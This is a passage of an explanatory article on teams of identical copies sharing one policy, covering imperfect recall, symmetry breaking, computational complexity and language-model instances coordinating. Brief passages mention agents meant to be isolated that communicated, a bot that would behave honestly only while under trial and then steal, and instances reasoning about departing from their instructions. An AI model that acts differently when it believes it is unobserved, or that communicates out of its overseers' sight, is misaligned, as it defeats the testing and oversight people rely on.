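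Instability can help a team. If Auto drifts to 0.51, Mobile does strictly better by driving home, and if the taxis keep adjusting separately, they can end up earning 2. Instability can also hurt the team if the copies react at the same time. Suppose a tiny bonus gives each taxi a slight preference for trips to work. Both were indifferent before, so both now switch to work and the team earns 1. Emmons and colleagues simulated such simultaneous switches in randomly generated games, where unstable optima are common, and the average payoff fell by 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game.

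They also show why the theorem has to exclude degenerate games. Two copies each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if either chooses a, 1 + ε if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. The best shared policy is always to choose a, since copies that share any other policy risk the −10. This policy is deterministic, but the payoff still rises by εδ² if one copy moves a small probability δ from a to b and the other moves δ from a to c. A copy that deviates on its own loses nothing, because the other still chooses a, so there is no loss to outweigh the gain from deviating together.

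### Ways to tell copies apart

The copies in these examples lose because they receive the same observation and so share an information set. Anything that gives them different observations splits the set, which for the forgetful agent corresponds to remembering more.

The simplest remedy is a label, such as a serial number that the software can read. The shared policy can then give taxi 1 and taxi 2 different instructions, and the taxis earn 2. A team may need fewer labels than it has members. The four robot butlers at the corners of a square earn 6.63 with one shared policy. Emmons and colleagues point out that if only robots at opposite corners share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink. Every group of guests can then reach both, which raises the total to 8.

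Memory also works if the copies play repeatedly. Suppose the taxis toss coins until they make different trips, and then each repeats its last trip. They fail once on average before they split up, so over any number of days they expect to lose at most 1 in total. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar rule for the two players who earn 12 for matching on one of three colours that they can't tell apart, or 10 for matching on red. Each player first picks one of the three at random. After a match they repeat it, and after a mismatch each keeps its own colour or takes the other's, with equal probability. They lose an average of 16 points before they match, so this rule beats always playing red over eight rounds or more.

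Copies can use messages to share what each has seen. When the two robots arrive at one resource and each knows only its own need, they earn at most 5.04 with a shared policy but can earn 5.25 with separate policies. If each also knew the other's need, they would earn 5.5 with a shared policy under which a robot acts aggressively only when its need is high and the other's is low.

Copies that have all seen the same things need randomness before they have anything useful to send each other. Computer scientists call this problem electing a leader among identical machines, and Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that it is impossible without randomness. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that as soon as one machine declares itself leader, so do all the others in the same position. Coin tosses help because they can come out differently on different machines. Giving each machine its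 own number also solves the problem, since the machines can agree that the lowest number wins.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) applies this to neural networks that share one policy. At every step, each copy broadcasts a random number, and the numbers determine the copies' ranking. Each copy then ignores information about copies ranked below it. In the XOR game, this method succeeded every time. Ordinary shared policies succeeded half the time if they drew their actions at random, and never if each copy took its most probable action. When three copies had to choose three different actions, the success rate was 1.0 with the ranking and 0.22 with an ordinary shared policy. Replacing the ranking with unstructured noise gave no improvement over an ordinary shared policy.

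The messages can be short. If ten copies each send ten random bits, all ten strings differ about 96% of the time, and the copies can then rank themselves by their strings and each take a different task. Learning to use the messages is harder. Patil and colleagues could not get training to converge with five agents and five actions. In a food-gathering task, however, copies did about as well without the ranking, because they were in different places and already saw different things. Amir and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the advantage of separate policies disappeared as they gave agents richer observations.

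Copies cannot use a signal that they all see in the same way to take different roles. Suppose both taxis hear the same coin toss on the radio. Their policy can have one probability for heads and another for tails, but after either result they face the original game and earn at most 1.5. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that two agents with separate policies can use a shared coin to choose at random between the two winning combinations of the XOR game and never fail. One agent has to respond to heads as the other responds to tails, which copies of one policy cannot do. Patil and colleagues' random numbers are also public, but they let copies take different roles because each copy knows which number is its own.

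Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, study machines that may share sources of randomness. If the machines communicate only through a public board, they can eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one machine has a source to itself, because machines with the same source post the same messages forever.

Private, numbered channels between the machines can help them choose a leader. Suppose two of five machines share one source of randomness and the other three share another. Each machine in the pair can match itself with one of the three, which leaves one machine over to be the leader. This is guaranteed to work only if the group sizes have no common factor above 1, so it can fail with groups of two and four. The problem also arises in practice. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000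 supposedly independent devices had generated the same security keys. Instances of one language model can also fail to make different choices, even though they draw their words at random.

### Labels in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train teams of agents met this problem early. Tan used a single shared policy for several agents in 1993, and other groups applied the method to deep neural networks in 2017. By then Foerster and colleagues were adding a label to each agent's observation so that the agents could behave differently. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) recounts this history and proves that, with such labels, a shared policy can in principle reproduce any set of separate policies by reading label i and doing whatever agent i's own policy would do.

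A network may still fail to learn that policy. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on two repeated games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and another that rewards them for all choosing the same one. The table gives the average reward, out of a maximum of 1.

| Agents | Different actions: shared | Shared with label | Separate | Same action: shared | Shared with label | Separate |
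|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Labels helped when the agents had to differ, but far less than Terry and colleagues proved possible. The labels also made it harder for agents to learn to match, which unlabelled copies did perfectly.

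Tessera and colleagues attribute the problem to conflicting updates. If two agents have similar observations but need different actions, training pushes the same network weights in opposite directions. When the researchers hid the observations and gave the network only the labels, it did better at every team size in the game that rewards different actions. Most tasks require observations, so they built a second network that takes an agent's label as input and outputs the weights of that agent's policy. In a task where four agents need different roles, this method performed as well as separate policies.

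### When more recall helps

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an agent would gain from a perfect memory. The value of recall is the best payoff the agent could get if it remembered everything it once knew, divided by the best payoff it can get now. This ratio is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3 for the driver and 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4/3 for the taxis.

For a single agent, the ratio is at least 1 because the agent can always ignore what it remembers. It is exactly 1 if the game has no absentmindedness and no chance moves. For example, once the taxis have serial numbers, letting Mobile watch Auto choose does not improve their best plan.

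For problems with absentmindedness but no chance, Berker and colleagues give an easily calculated upper limit on how much perfect recall can multiply the agent's payoff. They consider an agent who randomizes, choosing each action in the proportion it occurs in the run with the highest payoff. On the driver's way home he continues once and exits once, so he would toss a fair coin at each intersection and get home a quarter of the time. Perfect recall can therefore multiply his payoff by at most 4. The true figure is 3, partly because he also earns something when he reaches the motel.

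Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it chooses left five times and then right five times, and it immediately forgets each choice. Its best policy is to toss a coin for each choice, which succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. With perfect recall it would always succeed, so it would do 1,024 times as well, which equals the limit. For the ten copies of which exactly one must act, the limit is about 26 but the actual ratio is only 2.6, because ten different runs lead to success, one for each copy that might act.

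Chance can cause losses that labels don't prevent. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, chance picks one of n actions, and the agent must choose that action twice but forgets which it was after the first time. If two copies take the agent's place, one sees the action that chance picked, and the other knows only that it is the second copy. They succeed with probability 1/n, and to do better, the first copy must send the second a message.

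More recall can lower the payoff a team actually reaches, though it never lowers the best payoff the team could reach. Suppose two labelled copies choose left or right in turn. They earn 1 if both choose left, 0.1 if the first chooses right and the second left, and nothing otherwise. If the second copy can't see the first one's choice, it should always choose left. The first should then choose left too, so the only stationary policy earns 1.

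Suppose the second copy now sees the first one's choice, and its policy is to answer left with right and right with left. The first copy then does best by choosing right, and the team earns 0.1. This policy passes both the causal and the evidential test, because the first copy never chooses left and so the second copy never gives its bad answer. An example from Berker and colleagues works the same way, and the worse payoff can be arbitrarily close to zero.

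A stricter test rules out such policies by also requiring sensible choices in situations that the agent would reach only through small random errors. With perfect recall, only the best plans pass this test, so gaining perfect recall can't lower the payoff of a single agent that passes it. A partial improvement in recall still can. The two copies that always choose A, although B would earn them more, pass the evidential test only once they have serial numbers.

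Recall can also hurt when other players are involved. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice considers giving her savings to an investment bot, which starts with a free trial. If the bot cheats during the trial, it gets caught and the game ends. If it can't tell whether the trial is over, it does better to behave honestly throughout, so Alice trusts it and both profit. With perfect recall, the bot would behave honestly during the trial and then steal her money. Alice expects this and doesn't invest, so both are worse off.

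## How hard the best shared policy is to find

The policies of the driver and the taxis have only one or two probabilities, so the best ones were easy to find by hand. A team with many actions or observations has a policy with many probabilities, and no known method quickly finds the best one in every case. Stationary points are much easier to find, and developers who train one network for all the copies are in effect searching for one.

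### Why the optimum is hard to compute

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which here is the size of the decision tree. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but this is unproved (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, 2026).

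Finding the best shared policy is NP-hard even with only two copies. Suppose each copy names one member of a club, and they score 1 if they name two different people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. If the largest group in which everybody knows everybody has k members, the best shared policy is to name one of those k at random. The copies then fail only when they name the same person, so they score 1 − 1/k on average. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that no other policy does better. We can therefore calculate k from the best average score, and finding k is a classic NP-hard problem.

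The copies have trouble only because they must share a policy. If they could follow different policies, one could always name Ann, the other could always name her friend Ben, and they would earn 1. In any game of this form, a programmer who can give the two players different instructions only needs to find the largest entry in the payoff table.

Any polynomial in a policy's probabilities is the payoff of some team of copies, so the known hardness results for polynomials also apply to these teams. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) use this to prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with a single information set and a tree of depth 3. One of the three levels is a chance move that picks a term of the polynomial, and the club game doesn't need that move.

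The problem stays hard even if no run visits an information set twice. Tewolde and colleagues show this with a standard logic puzzle, which asks whether a list of clauses like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" can all be true at once. In a team version, chance picks a clause, and three copies each hear the name of one of its variables and answer "true" or "false". They earn 1 if their answers satisfy the clause. A copy that hears "x" doesn't know which clause chance picked, so its answer has to suit every clause that contains x. Some policy earns 1 on average if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

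With perfect recall, an agent can quickly find its best policy by working backwards from the end of the tree, choosing an action at each information set after it has chosen for the later ones. The clause game has no such starting point, because the best answer for x depends on the answers for y and z, which depend on x through other clauses.

A good approximation can be just as hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and any fixed margin below 1/8, it is NP-complete to distinguish teams that can reach a target payoff from teams whose every policy falls short of it by at least that margin. The clause game shows where the 1/8 comes from. If the copies toss a fair coin for every answer, all three answers are wrong one time in eight, so they earn 7/8 without any planning, and improving on that is hard.

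In the club game, the best payoffs for different group sizes can be so close that only a very accurate estimate can distinguish them. For groups of 100 and 101 people, they differ by about 0.0001. The exact best probabilities may also be irrational, like the robot butlers' 2 − √2, in which case a computer can't write them as fractions. Finding the exact optimum may be harder than any problem in NP.

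### Why stationary points are easier

In the club game, anyone can find a stationary point quickly by starting with one person and adding people who know everyone already in the group until nobody else qualifies. If the final group has m members, naming one of them at random earns 1 − 1/m. A copy gains nothing by naming an outsider instead, because every outsider is a stranger to at least one member.

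The search can end well short of the best policy. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl all know one another, while Dora and Eve know only each other. A search that starts with Dora ends with naming Dora or Eve at random, which earns 1/2. This is a local optimum because a copy that names Ann while its twin names Dora or Eve earns nothing. Naming Ann, Ben or Carl at random would earn 2/3.

Stationary points aren't this easy to find in every game. The relevant class of problems is CLS, short for "continuous local search". In these problems, one searches a smooth function over a bounded region for a point where following the slope no longer improves the value. Such a point always exists and is easy to check, and a problem with both properties can't be NP-hard unless a widely held belief about NP is false. A problem is CLS-complete if it is in CLS and is as hard as any other problem there. Nobody has a fast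 method for CLS-complete problems when the answer must be accurate to many digits, and such a method would break some proposed cryptography.

Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, prove that finding a stationary shared policy is CLS-complete even for two copies that act once each. The result concerns very high precision. They point out that gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, is fast enough for moderate precision. Its running time grows as a power of the accuracy required, so if the power is 2, each further decimal place takes a hundred times as long. Computing a policy to three decimal places is usually still practical.

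*Imperfect-Recall Games* by Tewolde and colleagues collects the results for a single agent, which also apply to a team of copies. The first row of the table covers deciding whether a target payoff can be achieved, and the other two cover finding a policy.

| Policy sought | Moderate precision | High precision |
|---|---|---|
| Planning-optimal | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Passes the evidential test | Fast | PLS-complete |
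| Action-optimal (passes the causal test) | Fast | CLS-complete |

PLS is the counterpart of CLS for searches that move step by step through a finite set of options. The fast result for the evidential test assumes a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Without that limit, finding a policy that passes is NP-hard, because in a game with one information set only the global optimum passes. The club game has no such limit, since it has one action per member.

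Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the causal test is preferable because policies that pass it are easier to find. That is a reason to use the test as a search target. But these policies are easier to find because there are more of them, including very bad ones, so the easier search is little evidence about how a copy should reason.

Tewolde and colleagues place the problem of finding an action-optimal policy in CLS only where one can easily calculate a minimum visit frequency for every information set that a policy reaches at all. They need this condition because, where runs seldom reach a set, a tiny error in the slope can mean a large error in a copy's gain. The minimum is 1 for the driver and 2 for the two taxis. The condition matters only for showing that the problem is no harder than CLS, since the problem is at least that hard with or without it.

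In the newest result, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, 2026) prove that finding an exact action-optimal policy is CLS-complete even with no absentmindedness, two actions per information set and a tree of depth 3. For example, chance might draw a pair of labels from a list and give one label to each of two copies. Each copy answers 0 or 1, and the payoff depends on the pair and the answers.

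The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues works much like Gilboa's splitting of the driver. It replaces each square, such as p², with a product of two separate variables. As in Gilboa's version, the two variables can settle at different values, as when one driver always continues and the other always exits. The proof therefore adds terms to the polynomial so that either the two variables match or other variables give a solution to the original problem.

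### Teams with a fast method

These results do not apply to some teams. When a team has one information set and two actions, its payoff is a function of a single variable, and a computer can check all the function's peaks.

*Simplifying imperfect recall games* by Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) identifies a larger group of easy cases. It starts from trees with "A-loss recall", for which fast methods of finding the best policy already existed. In these trees, the agent forgets only which actions it took. It still remembers that it made a choice, and it remembers everything it learned from chance.

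Their new idea is to reorder the choices. In their coin game, Alice and Bob each pick a side of a coin after the roll of a die. They win if the sides match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice can tell which pair of numbers the roll belongs to (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), and Bob sees nothing. If Alice goes first in the tree, the joint player learns something about the die and forgets it before Bob chooses. If Bob goes first, the joint player forgets only Bob's choice, so the tree has A-loss recall. The payoff polynomial is the same in both orders, because the order of the factors in a product doesn't matter.

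Gimbert and colleagues give a fast procedure that finds such a reordering whenever one exists. If none exists, another of their methods produces an equivalent tree with A-loss recall, but that tree can be exponentially larger. Both methods require that no run visits an information set twice, so they can help a programmer whose copies always have different labels or observations, but they don't apply to two taxis that see the same thing.

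### What pooled training does

Developers of multi-agent systems rarely write down the polynomial. They let the copies act, record the team's reward, and use the experience of all the copies to update one network. Emmons and colleagues quote a finding by Foerster and colleagues that sharing parameters was "crucial for reaching the optimal protocol". With shared parameters, each run with n copies provides n sets of experience for the same policy, and the search covers far fewer policies. Ten robots with three actions each have 59,049 deterministic joint plans, but only three if they must all act alike.

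The taxi example shows how the pooled update works. Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and the probability w of driving to work is a logistic function of θ, so a small increase in θ raises w by about w(1 − w) times that increase. After each run, the training method raises the probability of whatever each taxi did, in proportion to the team's reward.

Suppose w is 0.3. The team earns 1.7 on average if Auto drives to work and 1.3 if Auto drives home. Auto's experience therefore raises θ at an average rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.084. Mobile's experience raises θ at the same rate, so pooling the two gives 0.168. The slope of the team's payoff, 1 + 2w − 2w², with respect to θ is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, which is also 0.168.

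The same holds for any number of copies, each pictured with its own dial. Pooled training adds up the effects of small changes to one copy's policy at a time and moves the shared policy in the direction of the total. It therefore climbs towards a stationary point, and which one it reaches depends on the starting policy.

In the game where two copies earn 1 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B, training leads to all-A if the starting probability of B is below 1/3, and to all-B if it is above. If developers pick that probability uniformly at random, a third of their training runs end at the worse policy. If the copies instead earn 100 when both choose B, the share falls to about 1%. Expected reward is lowest at exactly 1/3, and the gradient there is zero, but random variation in the rewards will soon push a run that starts there away from that point.

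Training can also stay near a bad stationary point for a long time before leaving it. On the three-intersection road, always exiting earns nothing, and the payoff rises very slowly at first as the probability of continuing increases. With the same kind of network as for the taxis, the update is about 320 times smaller when that probability is 1% than when it is 50%. A developer who looked only at the reward might conclude that training had finished.

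### Where the guarantee fails

A policy that is locally optimal in its action probabilities is guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium. But training adjusts a network's parameters, and it can stop at a policy that isn't an equilibrium.

Suppose each taxi in the permit example can see its permit, but the network they share is too simple to use it. A higher probability of driving to work helps one taxi as much as it hurts the other, so the pooled update is zero everywhere, and the team earns 1. Yet a taxi with the work permit would raise the team's payoff if it alone always drove to work. The policy is therefore the best this network can produce, but it isn't an equilibrium among taxis that could act on the permits they see.

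A richer network can also get stuck. If its probability for some action falls to zero, the copies never try that action, so they never learn how good it is. In the S-shaped example, the factor w(1 − w) shrinks the update as the probability approaches zero, however large the gain would be.

Training can also stop too early when robots draw their steering angles from a bell curve. If the angles near the current one are bad, it may stop even though one robot would gain by steering quite differently. Emmons and colleagues also warn that developers may have no way to check how close a trained policy is to a local optimum.

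### The 2022 experiment on sampled games

Emmons and colleagues tested how often local search finds the best shared policy in very small games. They generated 100 random games and 100 coordination games for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions. In the random games, every outcome had a payoff drawn from −100 to 100. In the coordination games, players earned between 0 and 100 if they all chose the same action, and otherwise lost up to 100.

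They ran two methods on every game, ten times each from random starting policies. One was a standard optimisation routine, and the other was the replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which an action becomes more common in proportion to how common it already is and how much better than average it does. Since finding the optimum is NP-hard, they treated the best of each game's twenty results as the optimum.

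That solution involved randomizing in 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on the size, and in none of the coordination games. The randomized solutions are the ones that become unstable once copies can change in different directions. A single run found the best solution up to 93% of the time in the smallest random games, but only 30% of the time in some of the larger ones. The lowest rate was 24%, in coordination games with five players and five actions.

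In those coordination games, the best policy is for all players to choose the action with the highest payoff for matching, which a programmer could find by comparing five numbers. Local search usually fails to find it because each of the five ways of matching is a local optimum, and a run tends to settle on whichever one its starting point favours.

Restarts helped a great deal. In every type and size of game, the best of ten runs matched the best solution found in all twenty runs at least 87% of the time. If each run succeeds 24% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 94% of the time; the observed rate for the hardest coordination games was 90%. All these rates may be too high, because the best of the twenty runs counts as a success even when all twenty missed the true optimum.

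### The 2026 benchmark

Tewolde and colleagues studied much larger problems in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. Their benchmark has 61 decision trees, the largest with about 23 million nodes. Some trees model testing an agent in simulation, some model searching for suitable candidates under privacy rules, and the rest are random.

The benchmark compares three approaches. Gurobi, a commercial solver, looks for the global optimum and, if it finishes, is guaranteed to have found it to within a small tolerance. Gradient methods follow the slope, and the versions tested are a basic one, an "optimistic" one and AMSGrad, which adapts its step sizes as it goes. Regret matching comes from research on poker and other two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy,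 then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. The variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero after every step, and "predictive" versions of both use the latest slopes as a forecast of the next ones.

If RM+ starts at w = 0.3 in the taxi problem, driving to work does better than the policy and driving home does worse, so only work has a positive total and w jumps to 1. Home then looks much better, and w falls to 0.22. The next values are 0.45 and 0.48, and w soon settles near the best policy, 0.5. RM+ has no step size to choose, whereas gradient methods can be slow or erratic if the step size is wrong.

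The local methods stopped when the policy was within one millionth of satisfying the conditions for a stationary point, or when they reached 6,000 steps or the time limit, usually four hours. The researchers ran each method from twelve random starts and reported the median. They tried 4 step sizes for the simpler gradient methods and 27 settings for AMSGrad, and kept the setting that converged fastest. In the table, "converged" means the method finished in time, and the last column counts ties.

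| Method | Converged | Reached the highest payoff of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

Gurobi finished on only 17 of the 61 problems, all of them small. On a simulation problem with 34,000 nodes, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes to prove that the best payoff was 10.44. Regret matching reached the same payoff in under three seconds. On another with 540,000 nodes, Gurobi had reached only 6.41 when it hit the time limit, while every local method reached 8.54.

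AMSGrad converged most often, but not always to a good policy. On a candidate-search problem with 2.2 million nodes, it finished in 23 minutes with a payoff of 15.87, while RM+ took more than three hours and reached 16.36. The higher payoff could easily justify the extra time if the team will use its policy many times.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that in the problems they discuss, local methods found the optimum whenever Gurobi could confirm it. Their full results include problems where the local methods did worse. On a random problem with 7,000 nodes, Gurobi proved that the best payoff was 0.53, but the local methods typically stopped at about 0.50. On three random problems with 24,000 to 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but still found better policies than the local methods did, with payoffs up to 0.05 higher. The local methods' success in the simulation problems may therefore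 depend partly on the structure of those problems.

There was little theory to explain why regret matching should work here. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) has since proved that a version of RM+ converges to an approximate stationary point. Plain regret matching can take exponentially long to reach one.

A stationary point can still be a poor policy, as examples constructed by Tewolde and colleagues show. One corresponds to four copies with two actions, which earn 8/3 if they split evenly and nothing otherwise. If each copy takes the first action with probability x, the expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², which has a maximum of 1 at x = 1/2. Unless regret matching starts at exactly x = 1/2, it jumps at once to a policy in which all four copies choose the same action. This policy earns nothing, but no copy can raise the payoff by changing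 its action alone, so regret matching stays there. Gradient ascent reaches the optimum if it starts close enough. In another example, gradient methods that start near the middle stop at a poor local optimum, while regret matching jumps past it to the best policy.

Both kinds of method fail in a third example, which one can picture with a hundred copies. They receive 0.1 in every run, lose 2 if the first fifty all choose action B, and gain 10 if all hundred do. If each copy chooses B with probability x, the payoff is

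0.1 − 2x⁵⁰ + 10x¹⁰⁰.

Always choosing B earns 8.1. But the payoff falls as x rises from 0 to about 0.955, so a local method that starts anywhere in that range ends at a payoff of about 0.1. With a random start, this happens about 95% of the time, and larger teams can bring this share arbitrarily close to 100%. A designer would need about fifteen random restarts for an even chance of finding the better policy. Checking the two deterministic policies would find it immediately.

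## What happens when instances of one language model play together

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. A computer draws one word from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The text so far is called the context, and the numbers that training sets inside the network are called the weights. All instances of one model have the same weights, so they share a policy, which turns a context into probabilities for replies.

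Instances of one language model are copies, but they can't always be treated as a single agent with imperfect recall. Whether they can depends on what input each instance receives, how it samples its words, what information it can get from the others, and whether they all have the same goal.

### Contexts as information sets

Two instances are in the same information set if they have exactly the same context. If their prompts (the instructions and questions they start from) differ by even one word, the policy can specify different actions for them, so they are in different information sets.

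Instances with the same prompt soon have different contexts, because each adds its own randomly sampled words. Many models write long reasoning before they answer. We can still put these instances in one information set by counting the whole reply, including the reasoning, as a single action. The probability of an answer is then the sum of the probabilities of all replies that end in it, which is the same for every instance with that prompt.

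A difference in context helps only if the policy uses it. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two instances of one model try to clear eight coloured balls from a table within ten steps. At each step, the instances picked balls simultaneously without communicating, and if both picked the same ball, neither got it. With identical prompts and no randomness, they never cleared the table. Calling one instance "Leader" and the other "Follower" put them in different information sets, but they still never succeeded. The labels did not specify which ball each instance should take, and the model did not produce a rule of its own.

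Yuan and colleagues call this the "symmetry trap". They point out that instances drawing from the same probabilities can always collide, so randomness never makes them fully reliable. In this game, though, collisions need not cause much delay. If both instances picked evenly among the remaining balls, they would choose different ones with probability 7/8 at first, and then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as the balls ran out. They would finish in 5.7 steps on average, and within ten steps about 98% of the time. Even unlabelled copies could have done far better, so the instances failed mainly because their shared policy was poor.

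Asking each instance to predict its twin did not solve the problem. The predictions were more than 90% accurate when both instances had to pick the same target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to pick different ones. An instance that expects its twin to take the red ball may switch to the blue one, but the twin can reason the same way and switch too. Yuan and colleagues did better with a prompt that asks each instance to work out how the whole team should divide the work and then take the part that fits its role. Across their tasks, which included both same-target and different-target cases, the success rate was 99.6% with this prompt and 71.1% when instances predicted each other.

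A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0, the computer always takes the most probable word, so instances with the same context give the same reply. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) notes that two such instances earn the highest possible payoff in a game that rewards matching and the lowest in a game that rewards differing. At higher temperatures, each instance makes its own draw, provided the instances don't share a random seed.

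### Phones out of contact

In the recommender system that Tewolde and colleagues described in 2023, each phone needs its own independent draw because it must act alone for a day. Suppose each phone can show one of two articles, and the day's experiment succeeds if each article appears on at least one phone. If every phone shows the first article with probability p, then n phones succeed with probability

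1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A policy without randomness always fails, and the best policy is p = 1/2. Two phones face the same problem as the taxis and succeed half the time, but ten phones succeed 99.8% of the time. Sharing one policy barely lowers their success rate, because the designers don't mind which phone shows which article.

The loss is larger with more articles. If twenty phones each pick one of ten articles at random, they cover an average of 8.8 articles. Ten phones with separate instructions could cover all ten.

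In practice, each phone may know a lot about its user, so the phones have different contexts. The users' tastes could then provide the variety, as the coins that placed the taxis did. But if only football fans see the football article, the designers can't tell whether other people would have liked it, so the phones may still have to randomize.

### Memory and messages

When the phones upload their results in the evening, the designers can pool them and send them to every phone. The next day's contexts then include the results from all the phones, so the system as a whole has forgotten less. The phones still share an information set because they all receive the same results. If each phone kept only its own results, their contexts would differ, but none would include what the others had found.

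In *LoopBench* (2025), instances arranged in a ring repeatedly choose one of two colours and try to differ from their neighbours. The rings have 3, 5 or 11 members, and because these numbers are odd, at least one pair of neighbours must choose the same colour. Each instance receives a record of its own and its neighbours' past colours, and its own private notes from earlier rounds. As with identical machines trying to elect a leader, the instances' records can differ only after random draws have led them to choose different colours.

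Messages can also restore recall, as they did for the two robots that each knew only its own need. A developer who analyses instances as separate should check that they are isolated. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

Developers sometimes want a system to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention an assistant that takes over a car when the driver makes a major error. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is to decide what to do, but privacy rules may forbid it to store information about that person. They also mention running one instance in simulation to test whether another can be trusted in the real world. If an instance can't tell the simulation from reality, both situations are in one information set and the shared policy has to work for both.

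### Users with different aims

The phones form a common-payoff team because they all work for the same designers. Two instances that bid for the same flat on behalf of two buyers don't form such a team, because one buyer's gain is the other's loss, even though the instances run one policy and may have similar prompts. A forgetful agent would have no single payoff to maximise, so the result that a local optimum of the shared policy is a Nash equilibrium doesn't apply.

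Rivals can still have a common interest in one choice. Ballestero and colleagues give a numerical example in which two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each firm's AI system can read either the applicants' CVs or their reference letters, and both sources are equally informative. If the two systems read different sources, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If they read the same source, they make the same mistakes and the figure is 69%.

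The two firms are in the same position as the taxis for this choice. If both use the same model with the same prompt and no randomness, they always get 69%. If each instance tosses a fair coin, they average 71%. They could reach 73% by agreeing on who reads what, but competing firms may have no way to do so.

### The developer plans and the instance acts

The developer who trains the weights and writes the prompt is in the same position as the driver in the bar. The developer does not yet know which users will write or what they will ask, and so chooses a single policy to cover every situation an instance may meet. Emmons and colleagues compare this kind of planning to the veil of ignorance and give programming household robots as another example.

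An instance answering a user is in the position of the driver on the road. It may write out reasoning about which copy it is or whether to depart from its instructions, but the shared policy produces that reasoning too. If an instance abandons the plan with some probability in a given context, every other instance in that context does so with the same probability. To judge how well such reasoning works, a developer therefore has to consider its effect on all of them at once.

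The programmer in Wei Dai's version of the puzzle can set p to 2/3, but the developer of a language model can change its probabilities only indirectly, through training and prompts. The results can be far from what the developer wanted.

### Naming the same city, or a different one

Ballestero and colleagues tested this with questions that have many valid answers, such as "name any city in the world". They covered twelve topics, with three versions of each question. The first version accepted any valid answer, the second offered a reward for matching another language model's answer, and the third offered a reward for giving a different answer from the other model. In November 2025, they put every version of every question to 16 models, 50 times each, which produced 28,800 replies. They also recruited 301 people, who each answered all twelve questions in one of the versions and played for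 a one-dollar bonus.

The table shows how often two answers to the same question agreed.

| Who answered | Any answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Instances of two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The instances of one model fit the single-agent description closely. They had the same prompt, drew their replies independently, and shared a reward. If the policy gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two instances agree with probability

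p₁² + p₂² + …

The two instances' expected reward is this sum when they have to match and 1 minus this sum when they have to differ. The best shared policy for matching always gives the same answer, while the best one for differing spreads its probability evenly over all valid answers. With an even spread, two instances agree 8% of the time when naming a month, 4% when naming a letter, and almost never when naming a city.

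People were much worse than the models at matching and much better at differing. But compared with the best shared policy, the models did about equally badly at both, falling short by 28 percentage points when they had to match and about 25 points when they had to differ.

An agreement rate of 27% is equivalent to choosing evenly among fewer than four answers, but the models knew many more. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers (or as many as existed) and then pick one at random, two instances of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the original version. The more explicit instruction brought the shared policy closer to the best one, although the models still didn't draw evenly from their lists.

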